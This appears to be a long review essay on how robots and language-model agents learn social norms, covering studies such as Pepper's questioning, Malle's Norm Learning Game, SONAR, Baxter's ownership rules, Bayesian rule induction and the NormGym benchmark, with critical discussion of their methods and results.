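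The published results give intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of room type and action. In 18 of these, Pepper is certain after one answer. In the other six, it asked in both rooms of the same type and got a yes in one and a no in the other. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions across the ten places, so those six must be the only combinations it asked about twice. This means it got a different answer every time it asked about an action in a second room of the same type. The experimenter's answers drew on earlier norm studies, so these disagreements don't measure how much real libraries differ, but they do suggest that Pepper shouldn't have been certain about the other 18 combinations.

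The two libraries may also have different rules, for example if one is a reading room and the other a floor for group work. Pepper treats the answers it gets there as conflicting evidence about libraries in general, while a robot that stored norms for each building would have a definite answer for both.

### A starting list and a teaching game

Malle and colleagues proposed giving a robot a set of norms before it arrives, then having it refine them. The designers decide which community the robot will join and in what role, for example as a nurse's assistant on a hospital ward. They collect the norms for that role from surveys, training materials, hospital manuals and interviews, and put them in a table that shows how strongly the community demands or forbids each action in each context. The robot starts with this table and refines it with people from the ward.

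The way designers ask about norms affects which ones they find. In a second study, Malle and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of places and, for each place, 14 actions. Earlier participants had listed half of these actions as norms for that place and half as norms for other places. People accepted more than 90% of the place's own prescriptions, but also about half of those from elsewhere. They accepted about 80% of the place's own prohibitions and about 70% of those from elsewhere. A robot that asks yes-or-no questions, as Pepper did, will therefore get a yes to many rules that nobody would have brought up. Some will be real norms that were too obvious to list, and others may be rules that people accept only because the robot asked about them.

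Prohibitions also carry over better between places. Of the 80 prohibitions that people listed most often, only 37 belonged to a single place, a much smaller share than for prescriptions. A robot in an unfamiliar kind of room could sensibly start by assuming that many of the prohibitions it knows still apply, whereas Pepper starts with no such assumptions.

The robot refines its table in what Malle and colleagues call the Norm Learning Game. In the text version, a teacher tells the robot that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects them. If the robot has misjudged the context, the teacher names the right one. The teacher also adds missing norms, such as needing the chief physician's permission to pick up pain medication, and can change how much a norm matters, so that the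 robot announces itself before it goes through an open door. Mistakes in the game harm nobody, so the robot can learn that an action is forbidden by proposing it.

As the robot learns, its contexts become more specific. It may start with "be quiet in a patient's room" and later learn to answer when the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it brings medication. These rules conflict only if the robot treats "patient's room" as a single context. The same approach would solve the problem of Pepper's two libraries, but the robot needs separate evidence for each new context, and it can gather only a little by asking three questions per visit.

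To choose between a norm and its task, the robot treats efficiency as one more norm, perhaps with a force of 0.3 on the scale from −1 to +1. If announcing itself has a force of 0.6, the robot does so even when skipping it would save a few seconds. The robot is penalized for each violation but not rewarded for complying. Otherwise it could collect endless rewards for all the things it isn't doing, such as crashing into furniture.

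### How people choose to teach

Malle and colleagues left a full test of their method for later. Their laboratory's next experiments studied how people teach a robot when they can choose the teaching method. Most earlier programs let people either tell the robot what to do or score what it had done, but not both. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (Chi and Malle, 2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct the robot or evaluate an action it proposed, and 89.5% of them did both. Their choices depended on the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle's conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), adds another factor, the teacher's growing trust in the robot.

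A robot could learn from these choices, since a change in how somebody teaches may show what they think of its progress. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) criticises the many training methods that treat such variation as noise, because they might be discarding useful information. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) finds that people teach in five ways: they judge what the robot did, correct it, demonstrate, explain facts and goals, or deliberately hold back to let the robot try alone. A robot that takes silence for approval would misunderstand a teacher who is waiting to see whether it notices its own mistake.

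Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, wrote a program that learns from both instructions and scores, which other programs gave it in place of human teachers. A simulated robot had to cross a grid of 50 cells to a goal without entering cells of forbidden colours, which stood for prohibited rooms. The program raises the probability of an action when instructed to take it, and raises or lowers the probability of the action it has just taken in proportion to the score. More instruction kept violations low, while more scoring helped the robot reach the goal. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% scoring.

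Whether the teacher judged the robot's latest step or its long-term prospects mattered more than the exact mix. When the teacher judged only the latest step, robots that planned far ahead reached the goal and broke few rules. When the teacher judged long-term prospects, those robots still reached the goal but broke many rules, while shortsighted robots broke few rules but rarely reached the goal. The robot treated every score as a judgment of its latest step, so praise for getting closer to the goal could also reinforce a shortcut through a forbidden room. A nurse who says "well done" when a robot delivers medication might likewise reinforce a forbidden shortcut it took on the way.

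In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022) treat the norms of a context as a reward function, although Malle and colleagues had earlier objected that such a function doesn't separate personal preferences from community rules.

Teaching a robot also affects how much the teacher trusts it. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people to teach or supervise a virtual robot for 15 trials. The robot made many mistakes at first and almost none by the end. Teachers' trust held up better than supervisors' after the early mistakes, and teachers also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks. They took more credit for its improvement too, although the experimenters controlled its performance. Staff who have trained a robot may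 therefore trust it in situations they never taught it about. The title of a later paper by Chi and Malle, in Brown University's list of the laboratory's publications, puts more weight on performance: *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners* (2025).

### What SONAR learns and what its designers supply

In SONAR, by Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, the designers write the norms in advance as if-then rules, and the robot learns only what some of the words in them mean. One rule tells the robot to keep its voice low when a situation is personal. SONAR applies such rules with *fuzzy logic*, in which a measurement can fit a word to some degree. Two metres might count as a "low" distance to a degree of 0.8 and a "medium" distance to a degree of 0.2. Other rules are strict, such as the one against starting a topic before greeting the person. A reasoning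 program compares the robot's beliefs and goals with the rules and decides what to do next. The robot's replies are generated by DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit discussions that was advanced for 2022.

SONAR learns what "medium distance" means by collecting measurements from situations in which its rules call for a medium distance. Once it has enough, it centers its range for "medium" on their average and matches the range's width to their standard deviation. Unlike Fuse's distance program, SONAR has a record, written by its designers, of which distances belong to which situations. But like Fuse's program, it learns by averaging what people do, and complaints don't affect the average.

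Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested this learning only in simulation, with two invented societies whose members kept certain distances, volumes and amounts of movement in eight types of situation. In 40 runs of 1,000 observations each, the robot's estimates became fairly accurate soon after it had seen the required 10 or 40 examples of each type, even when it misjudged 20% of the situations. However, the simulated people followed exactly the rules the robot already had, so the test doesn't show what happens when a rule is wrong or missing. The two societies were also very similar. They used the same volumes, and a medium distance averaged 0.92 metres in one and 1 metre in the other.

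For their trial with people, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad switched the learning off, because a single session wouldn't have produced enough data. Twenty-five adults each talked to Nao, a small humanoid robot, once when it followed SONAR's rules and once when it ran as a plain chatbot with the same language model. They greeted it, put on a captain's hat, told it a secret, showed interest in an object and said goodbye. With SONAR, the robot responded as intended in 77% of cases on average. It treated all 25 people with respect when they wore the hat, but it also became deferential 11 times at the wrong moment, in some cases because it had seen the hat lying on the table. It noticed people's interest in an object only 52% of the time.

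Participants enjoyed the SONAR version more and found its behaviour more appropriate. In their summary, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad also report higher trust, but the ratings of trust itself didn't differ significantly. Participants were only more willing to follow the robot's advice. The SONAR version also asked more questions and moved more expressively, so people may have liked its liveliness as much as its appropriate behaviour. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad acknowledge that nobody can write rules by hand for every situation.

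### One teacher for the whole group

In all of these systems, one person or a small team stood in for the group. One experimenter typed every answer that Pepper received, and Ayub and Wagner assumed that the answers were correct. The robots that Hsiung and colleagues trained had one simulated teacher at a time, and SONAR's rules came from its designers. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023), a later study from Ayub's line of work, found that real users teach in such varied ways that the usual constrained tests are inadequate.

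A single teacher can report a rule accurately, but the robot can't tell from one answer whether the rest of the group would agree. Malle and colleagues therefore planned for the robot in the Norm Learning Game to compare feedback from many teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. Hsiung and colleagues still listed disagreement between people as a challenge for future work. Asking more people would reveal disagreement, but the robot would still need to decide whose answer to follow.

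Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, show how far such answers can differ. They asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China how a household robot should act in 15 situations. Participants rated possible responses from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). When the robot was asked to judge somebody's outfit, Americans preferred an honest answer (5.40) to a tactful one (3.94), while Chinese participants preferred tact (5.14) to honesty (4.69). If a pipe burst or a fire broke out while the owner was in the bathroom, Americans preferred that the robot go straight in (5.35) rather than knock first (4.32). Chinese participants slightly preferred that it knock first (4.79 against 4.56).

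Choosing a teacher from the right country wouldn't solve the problem. Average ratings for knocking differed by about half a point between the two countries, but the standard deviation within each was close to two points. Two people from the same town could easily give Pepper opposite answers about entering without knocking, and it would store [0, 0.5] or [0.5, 1] depending on whom it asked first.

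## A robot that learns ownership rules from corrections

Whether a robot may throw away a cup can depend on who owns it and who is asking. If the cup is Anna's, she can tell the robot to throw it away, but Ben can't. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system at Yale University that learns who owns what and which rules follow from ownership. They ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot that works at a table. Unlike Pepper, which asked what was allowed but never acted on the answers, Baxter starts clearing the table and learns when people tell it to stop.

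Tan and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has named the mug's owner, forbidden the robot to pick it up, and given the reason. If the speaker says only "Stop!", the robot has to infer both the owner and the rule.

### Rules, exceptions and likely owners

The robot stores each norm as an action and the conditions that forbid it. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to somebody. The conditions, called predicates, come from a fixed list that includes an object's owner, its colour and the area it is in. The robot may do anything that no norm forbids.

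Since the robot is rarely sure who owns something, a rule can apply to a degree. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule against binning it applies with a certainty of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that figure is above a threshold the user sets. It also keeps a list of instructions about single objects, so a rule can have exceptions. For example, the robot might be allowed to handle all of Blake's things except a favourite pencil.

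If somebody stops the robot from binning Anna's red cup, the robot starts with the broadest possible rule, "never bin anything", and adds conditions. It looks for a rule that still protects the cup but protects as few as possible of the things it may bin. If it has permission to bin a red napkin that belongs to nobody, "never bin red things" would wrongly protect the napkin, while "never bin things that belong to somebody" fits. "Never bin Anna's things" fits too, so the robot needs an example with another owner to choose between the two rules. If a person later allows something that a rule forbids, the robot changes the rule to exclude that case.

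People can also state a rule directly. When the robot hears "Don't touch my stuff!", it may narrow the rule to fit exceptions it already knows, because speakers often leave out details. It doesn't extend the rule to everybody's belongings, since a speaker who meant that probably wouldn't have said "my".

The robot guesses who owns an unclaimed object by comparing it with objects that people have claimed. It uses the object's position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. A separate statistical classifier for each person turns these cues into the probability that they own the object, so two people can both be likely owners of a shared object.

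### Dividing the blame for a correction

Suppose the robot bins a cup and Anna says "Stop!" The robot already knows that it mustn't bin other people's things, so the cup may be hers. But the home may also have a rule against binning any cup, perhaps because the staff wash and reuse them. Say that, before the correction, the robot thought it 30% likely that the cup was Anna's and 5% likely that there was a rule about cups. If these are independent, there are four possibilities:

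| | Rule against binning cups (5%) | No such rule (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's cup (30%) | 1.5% | 28.5% |
| Nobody's cup (70%) | 3.5% | 66.5% |

If people object whenever they have a reason and never without one, the correction rules out the 66.5% chance that Anna doesn't own the cup and there is no rule about cups. The other three possibilities add up to 33.5%. Those in which Anna owns the cup account for 30 of those 33.5 points, so the probability that it is hers rises to about 90%. The probability of the rule rises only to 15%. Ownership remains the more probable explanation because it was likelier beforehand. If the cup had stood by the sink, with only a 2% chance of being Anna's, the same correction would have raised the probability of ownership to 29% and that of the rule to 72%.

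The robot then bins a second cup, which also had a 30% chance of being Anna's, and she stops it again. If there were no rule about cups, both cups would have to be hers, and the probability of that was only 9% beforehand. The probability of the rule therefore rises to 37%. The probability that the first cup is Anna's falls from 90% to 74%, although she has said nothing more about it. This effect is called *explaining away*. As one cause becomes more likely, the evidence supports the other less.

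Trying a second cup from beside the sink would have been a better test. A correction would have raised the rule's probability to 90%, since ownership was unlikely to explain it. If nobody had objected, the robot could have dropped the rule and concluded that the first cup was Anna's.

People also combine evidence with prior expectations when they judge how widely a rule applies. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw people from unfamiliar groups break an unfamiliar rule. The adults' judgments of whom the rule covered depended on the violations they saw and on what they already knew about social categories.

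The robot can't do the full calculation, because it would need a prior probability for every possible rule, and Tan and colleagues had no principled way to choose these. Instead, if more than 10% of the instructions the robot has received conflict with its rules, it looks for a new rule. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and changes its beliefs about owners. A robot that has received fewer than ten instructions will therefore look for a new rule at the first conflict, since one in nine is 11%. After a hundred instructions that fit its rules, it would respond to each of the next eleven conflicts by changing its beliefs about owners, even if the cups clearly belonged to nobody.

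To update its beliefs about owners, the robot uses Bayes' rule:

P(Anna's | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Anna's) × P(Anna's) / P(forbidden)

The robot calculates P(forbidden) using only the rules it already has. If its only rule protects people's belongings, and Anna is the only person it knows, the probability that the cup is Anna's is 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. The robot is therefore certain after a single "Stop!". The full calculation gave 90% because it included the chance of a rule that the robot hasn't learned yet.

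### Twenty blocks and three owners

Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five each, and five belonged to nobody. Each person's blocks lay close together, and owners handled their own blocks far more often than other people's. The robot had to learn not to bin anybody's blocks, not to pick up those of person 2, and not to collect red ones. The table shows how often the rules it learned gave the right answer, averaged over 100 trials:

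| Share of instructions provided | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that allowed everything would score 58.3%, the study's baseline. A robot that refused to bin anything and allowed everything else would score about 75%, but it would miss every forbidden pick-up and collection. The learner scored only slightly more than this when given a quarter of the instructions. When instructions were few or ownership was uncertain, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones.

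The robot then had to collect or bin every block that the rules allowed, and was corrected after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes per 20 blocks in each task. A robot that never refused would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when binning. One that always refused would have made about 11 when collecting but only 5 when binning, because just five blocks were free to bin. The learner's advantage was that it did fairly well at both tasks.

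After learning the owners of half the blocks, the robot identified the owners of the rest with 90% accuracy. Adding inference from corrections didn't improve this, because the simulated teacher named the owners along with the permissions, leaving nothing to infer. Tan and colleagues also tried giving permissions without owners, so the robot had to infer ownership from a bare "Stop!" They report that it inferred the right owners but omit the figures because, they say, these follow from Bayes' rule. That is true only if the robot's rules are already correct. The harder problem, working out whether the robot was wrong about the rule or the owner, remains largely untested.

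There are three filmed demonstrations of the physical robot, Baxter, but no accuracy figures. In the first, Baxter tries to throw away a red object and a user called Xuan says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter finishes clearing the table but leaves the other red objects, having guessed correctly that they are Xuan's too. In the second, another user, Jake, asks Baxter to throw away one of Xuan's objects, and it refuses. Jake then claims that the object is his alone, and Baxter throws it away, so a user could get someone else's things thrown away by lying. In the third, Baxter learns from a few examples not to pick up things that belong to people.

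The system has no concept of borrowing, which is a problem because it uses recent handling as a clue to ownership. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this clue on its own in a simulated home with three family members and 34 objects. Their rule, modelled on that part of the Yale system, was that the last user is the owner. It was correct for every object that only its owner used, but for only 60% of those that others sometimes borrowed and 11% of those that several people shared.

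Their own system gives a language model the family's roles and each object's history, and asks a person when it is unsure. It identified the owners of 98.8% of the objects after asking about 28 questions, compared with 58.8% for the last-user rule. Without asking any questions, it identified only 57.4%.

A robot can also learn about ownership by watching for longer. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) uses Spot, a four-legged robot, to record who handles what over time. Its program correctly answered 84% of ownership questions about three hours of sitcom footage. In an office, the robot succeeded in at least nine of ten runs on each of five navigation tasks, such as finding a particular person's backpack. But the robot learns no rules, so it could find the backpack without knowing whether it was allowed to move it.

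### Newcomers who watch what others leave alone

Baxter learns rules only from what people tell it about its own actions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, which Tan later co-wrote with Ninell Oldenburg, agents learn only from what others do, and no agent sanctions another. They share a simulated orchard beside a river, where apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby or when the river is dirty. Each agent has its own land and the role of cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

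A newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible rules, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, and gives each a probability of 5%. It adopts a rule when the probability reaches 95%. Because it assumes that the others already know and share the rules, it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes. For each rule, it calculates how attractive each action would be if that rule held, and then updates:

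P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

P(action | rule) ∝ exp(value of the action if the rule holds)

In the experiments, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1. Suppose an agent is next to an apple on somebody else's land and can only take it or leave it. Without a rule against taking it, taking the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, and the agent leaves it 27% of the time. With the rule, both actions are worth 0, and the agent leaves it 50% of the time. Seeing one apple left alone raises the estimated probability that the rule exists from 5% to about 9%, and seeing ten in a row left alone raises it above 95%.

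Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one newcomer among three experienced agents that followed five rules. The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had needed millions in earlier work. By the end it had adopted 83% of the real rules, or roughly four, but also about nine rules that didn't exist, so only 32% of the rules it had adopted were real.

Many of the imaginary rules come from the same problem as Anna's cup. Considering every combination of 68 rules would take far too long, so the newcomer updates its belief in each rule as if it were the only one. When someone leaves an apple untouched on another person's land, that can count in full as evidence for "don't take apples", "don't enter other people's land" and "don't take apples from other people's land", even though any one of these rules would be enough to explain it.

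The newcomer also mistook circumstances for rules. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden then. It also doubted a real rule, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over apples and often failed, so after 300 steps the newcomer was only 40% sure the duty existed.

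In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each one that died. The prohibition on taking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a novice could watch all five others obey it. The group forgot its obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps, because these depended on an agent's role and a novice had only one other agent in the same role to learn from. Learning them was also harder because the agents randomly chose again every ten steps which uncertain rules to follow, so a cleaner could give up on its way to the river and leave the novice with less to observe.

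Three novices with no experienced agents to learn from also settled on shared rules, because each treated the others' tentative behaviour as evidence. Many of these rules were arbitrary, such as not moving when facing east.

### The words a rule needs

An explicit rule can cover objects that the robot has never seen. Once Baxter has learned not to bin people's belongings, it can apply the rule to a new mug as soon as it has guessed the owner. Fuse's quiz robot, by contrast, had to start again with each new word. People can also read an explicit rule such as "never bin cups", object to it and state a better one, which would be much harder with a table of learned values. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that norms without a language-like structure would be hard to combine, generalise, communicate and argue about.

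However, somebody has to choose the rules' vocabulary in advance. Tan and colleagues open with the example of a trash-collecting robot that should throw away an empty soda can but not an unopened one or a cherished photograph. Rules about owners, colours and areas can't express "empty" or "cherished", so the robot would have to learn about empty or cherished objects one at a time. The newcomer in the orchard had an easier task because its 68 candidate rules included all five real ones.

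*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the right rule is missing. In its example, a robot puts a glass beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and hears "Not there." The robot can't tell whether to avoid the laptop or the edge. The program generates about 1,800 possible rules from a hand-written grammar and updates their probabilities, much as in the orchard, but it also stores individual verdicts. It relies on these stored verdicts when a situation is nearly identical to an earlier one. Otherwise, it combines them with the rules and a simple statistical learner, giving more weight to whichever has predicted past feedback best.

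For the main test, on 150 simulated sites, Zhang and colleagues removed the whole family of rules that contained the correct one. In new situations, the program still made fewer wrong choices than memory alone (12.4 per 100 jobs against 15.1), so the remaining rules were useful approximations. But when situations often recurred, a version of the program without memory did worse than memory alone.

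In a smaller simulation, the program completed 96 of 120 jobs acceptably, compared with 94 for a recent language-model agent that kept its own notes on the rules. After unannounced rule changes, the language-model agent completed 23 of 30 jobs acceptably, compared with 21 for the program. The simulated feedback was always correct, which human feedback wouldn't be.

People could also make their corrections less ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that a person move an object in the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. If the person moves the laptop away and leaves the glass at the edge, the robot can infer that the laptop was the problem.

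Another approach is to let the robot's vocabulary grow. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) use spoken or written corrections to add features the robot lacks, broaden existing ones and ignore irrelevant ones. They tested this with people, but only on a simulated robot. Designers would no longer need to think of features such as "cherished" in advance, but a language model would decide how broadly each correction applies.

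## Newcomers in a simulated community with a hidden rule

Baxter and the newcomer in the simulated orchard could learn only rules built from terms their designers had chosen, but a language-model agent can propose any rule that can be stated in a sentence. Li and colleagues use NormGym to measure such agents' *normative competence*, the ability to work out from interaction what a community enforces and adjust their behavior to it.

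### Fifty invented norms

NormGym has ten small grid maps of places such as a café, a bank, a library and a hospital. On each map, 6 to 10 agents run errands, each wearing an orange, green or blue shirt that shows its social group. At every step, an agent moves one square or waits. A language model controls the newcomer, and a path-planning program controls each of the others. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and it can reach both without following the community's norm.

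Nothing physically prevents a violation, but a red X appears beside the violator for one step, where everyone can see it. The 50 norms, all of them arbitrary, belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | What decides whether a move is allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where the agent goes | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when it moves | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
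| Coordination | 16 | Where the others are | The line starts two squares to the left, then runs straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange agents sit top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right |

Formally, the newcomer observes the state s, which includes everyone's position, along with everyone's actions and sanctions. It doesn't observe the norm n*, which stays fixed. For each agent's move, the norm sets w to 1 if the move is permissible and to 0 if it isn't. The sanction ω and the newcomer's reward follow from that:

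ω = 1 − w

reward = task reward − λω

The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 points for each step and 5 for each collision it causes. The penalty λ for each violation is 20 points, which cancels the points from both goals. No shortcut can make up for that loss, since even 100 steps take away only 10 points.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, acting and revising its written guess at the norm. One of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can watch some violations. Li and colleagues then freeze the final guess and test the newcomer in each of three shirt colours, once in the café and once on another map. A test counts as a *joint success* if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm. Li and colleagues make the shortest route break the norm in every test, so that an agent can't pass by luck.

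### One forbidden door

Suppose the hidden norm is that nobody may leave through the bottom door. Early on, an orange agent leaves that way and gets a red X. Nine of the 50 norms are about doors, and five of those would explain the sanction. The newcomer hasn't seen the list, but it can narrow down the same possibilities by watching two green agents leave without a sanction:

| Possible rule | Orange leaves by the bottom door, red X | Green leaves by the left door, no X | Green leaves by the right door, no X |
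|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves by the bottom door | fits | fits | fits |
| Everyone leaves by the left door | fits | fits | ruled out |
| Everyone leaves by the right door | fits | ruled out | – |
| Orange left, green bottom, blue right | fits | ruled out | – |
| Orange right, green left, blue bottom | fits | fits | ruled out |

The sanction could also have had nothing to do with doors. For example, the rule might forbid moving on odd-numbered turns, but then any other agent that moved on the same turn would also have got a red X. A careful newcomer can therefore learn this norm without ever breaking it.

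In the test, the newcomer has to take a seat at the bottom right of the café and then leave by any door, the nearest being the bottom one. If the whole task takes 20 steps by that door and 26 by the right-hand one, breaking the norm earns 20 − 2 − 20 = −2 points and following it earns 20 − 2.6 = 17.4. On another map the furniture and routes are different, but "don't leave by the bottom door" still applies. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, passed all six tests of this norm, but it did worse in a rerun where the other agents also shared a harmless habit.

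### How the models scored

Most norms gave the models more trouble than that one. Task success in this table gives half credit for reaching only one goal:

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new map | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
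| Planner that ignores norms | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% | 100% |

Four smaller models with downloadable weights never got above 4% overall.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high when it knew the rule, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. It still made some mistakes when it knew the rule, mainly on procedure and allocation norms, where it had to count turns or keep track of who was sitting where.

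The ranking depends on the kind of norm. Opus 5 passed 66.7% of the café tests on lining up, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol passed 48.5% of those on allocation, compared with 30.3% for Opus 5. The overall gap could be partly due to chance. Each model went through the learning phase only once per norm, and all three café tests of a norm rely on the same final guess, so the 150 tests give little more information than 50 independent ones would.

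The 88% figure for humans counts only the best participant on each norm. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, who each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm. If each person had a 41% chance of passing, the best of four would pass 88% of the time. The average participant may therefore have done worse than Opus 5. Li and colleagues report the figure to show that people can solve the tasks, and it doesn't show that people in general are better at them.

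Li and colleagues didn't test newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Results from ARC-AGI-3 suggest that these models would do better. The test consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, with no community to learn from. Opus 5 held the record in July 2026 with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

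The way a test handles memory can affect scores as much as the model does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in NormGym, using settings that let the model keep its reasoning and condense long histories. NormGym gives each model a written record of only the last ten steps, so its scores may understate what the models could do with better memory.

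### New positions, new maps and new norms

A newcomer that has learned a norm might apply it only in situations it has already met, or also from new starting points, or even in new places. The café tests change everyone's starting positions and goals but keep the map, so they test the easiest kind of generalisation, to new starting points. Opus 5 scored 55.3% on them.

On a new map it passed 77 tests out of 150, compared with 83 in the café. Once a model has a written rule, it seems to apply it almost as well in a new place, though this may depend on the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 69.4% to 44.4% on access norms but rose from 45.5% to 57.6% on procedure norms. A rule like "Never move twice in a row" applies unchanged on any map, whereas a model has to match a rule about a door or a zone to the new floor plan. Each of these percentages comes from only 33 to 36 tests, so some of the difference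 is probably chance.

An ordinary reinforcement learner did much worse. Li and colleagues trained one neural network per norm for a million steps each, 5,000 times as long as the language models spent in the café. The better of two designs reached 12.7% joint success in the café and 2.0% on new maps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, it had learned to complete almost all of its errands in the café. With the penalties, which it could easily avoid by standing still, it waited on 55% of steps and did nothing else in a fifth of the café tests.

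A care robot that moves to another home would need a harder kind of generalisation, in which having learned some norms helps it learn new ones faster. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In one exercise, the model read a record of past events and picked the right norm from a list. In another, it chose a permissible action, and in a third, it judged whether another agent's move broke the norm. A fourth exercise combined choosing and judging.

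The model got better at the exercises themselves. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves under norms it had never seen rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%. But when it had to go into the café and learn one of those norms for itself, the best version, the combined one, reached only 13.7% joint success, compared with 0% for the untrained model. That is 7 passes out of 51, with three tests for each of 17 norms.

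It is hard to tell whether the exercises caused even that small gain. Before the exercises, three of the four versions practised on successful runs by other models. The version trained only to judge skipped this step and was the only one that didn't improve at all in the full test. The combined version also completed more of its task, 44.1% against 23.5%, so some of the gain may come from getting around the café better. Li and colleagues don't give a score for a model that had only the preliminary practice, which would have separated the effect of that practice from the effect of the exercises.

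The new norms also resembled the ones used in training. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each family of norms, so a model that had to learn one zigzag line had already been trained on other zigzags. Whether training on lines would help a model learn rules about seats remains untested. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

### The 173 moves that changed nothing

To see where learning failed, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every guess the models wrote, from 1 for an unrelated rule to 7 for the correct one. Thirty people checked a sample of 300 ratings and agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm and seeing red Xs.

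The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and barely at all after other agents complied. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group, and it kept this guess from step 40 to step 96. During that time, the other agents made 173 moves that would have broken the guessed rule, and none of those moves received a red X. The model dropped the guess only when one of its own moves received a red X.

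One of those moves should have been enough, because NormGym punishes every violation. Even if people objected to only one violation in ten, independently each time, the chance of 173 violations in a row without an objection would be about one in 80 million. The newcomers in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* couldn't have overlooked this kind of evidence, because their program recalculated the probability of every rule after every action, but a language model revises its guess only if something in its context prompts it to.

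GPT-5.6 Sol received more information about the newcomer's sanctions than about other agents'. The record of the last ten steps lists every agent's position but only the newcomer's sanctions, and it also keeps up to five of the newcomer's earlier sanctions. When another agent gets a red X, the mark appears in the picture for one step, and after that the model has no trace of it unless it wrote something down. To notice an unpunished move, the model has to compare an agent's last position with its present one and see that there is no X in the picture. With about three such moves per step, the model had plenty of chances to do this, but the record did not include a count of them.

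This may explain part of the difference between learning from one's own violations and learning from other people's. A fair comparison would log everyone's sanctions the same way. Compliance is also much more common than violation, so even a perfect learner would usually learn less from one compliant move than from one sanction. The 173 moves are still a failure, but both points make it harder to say how much of it is due to the models.

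Experiments with group chats suggest that models can learn a norm from seeing others follow it when the evidence is written out for them. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) gave models a conversation whose members followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word or responding to bad news without sympathy. Nobody broke the norm or was sanctioned. The model then had to write the next message. The researchers excluded any scenario in which a model's usual style of reply already fitted the norm.

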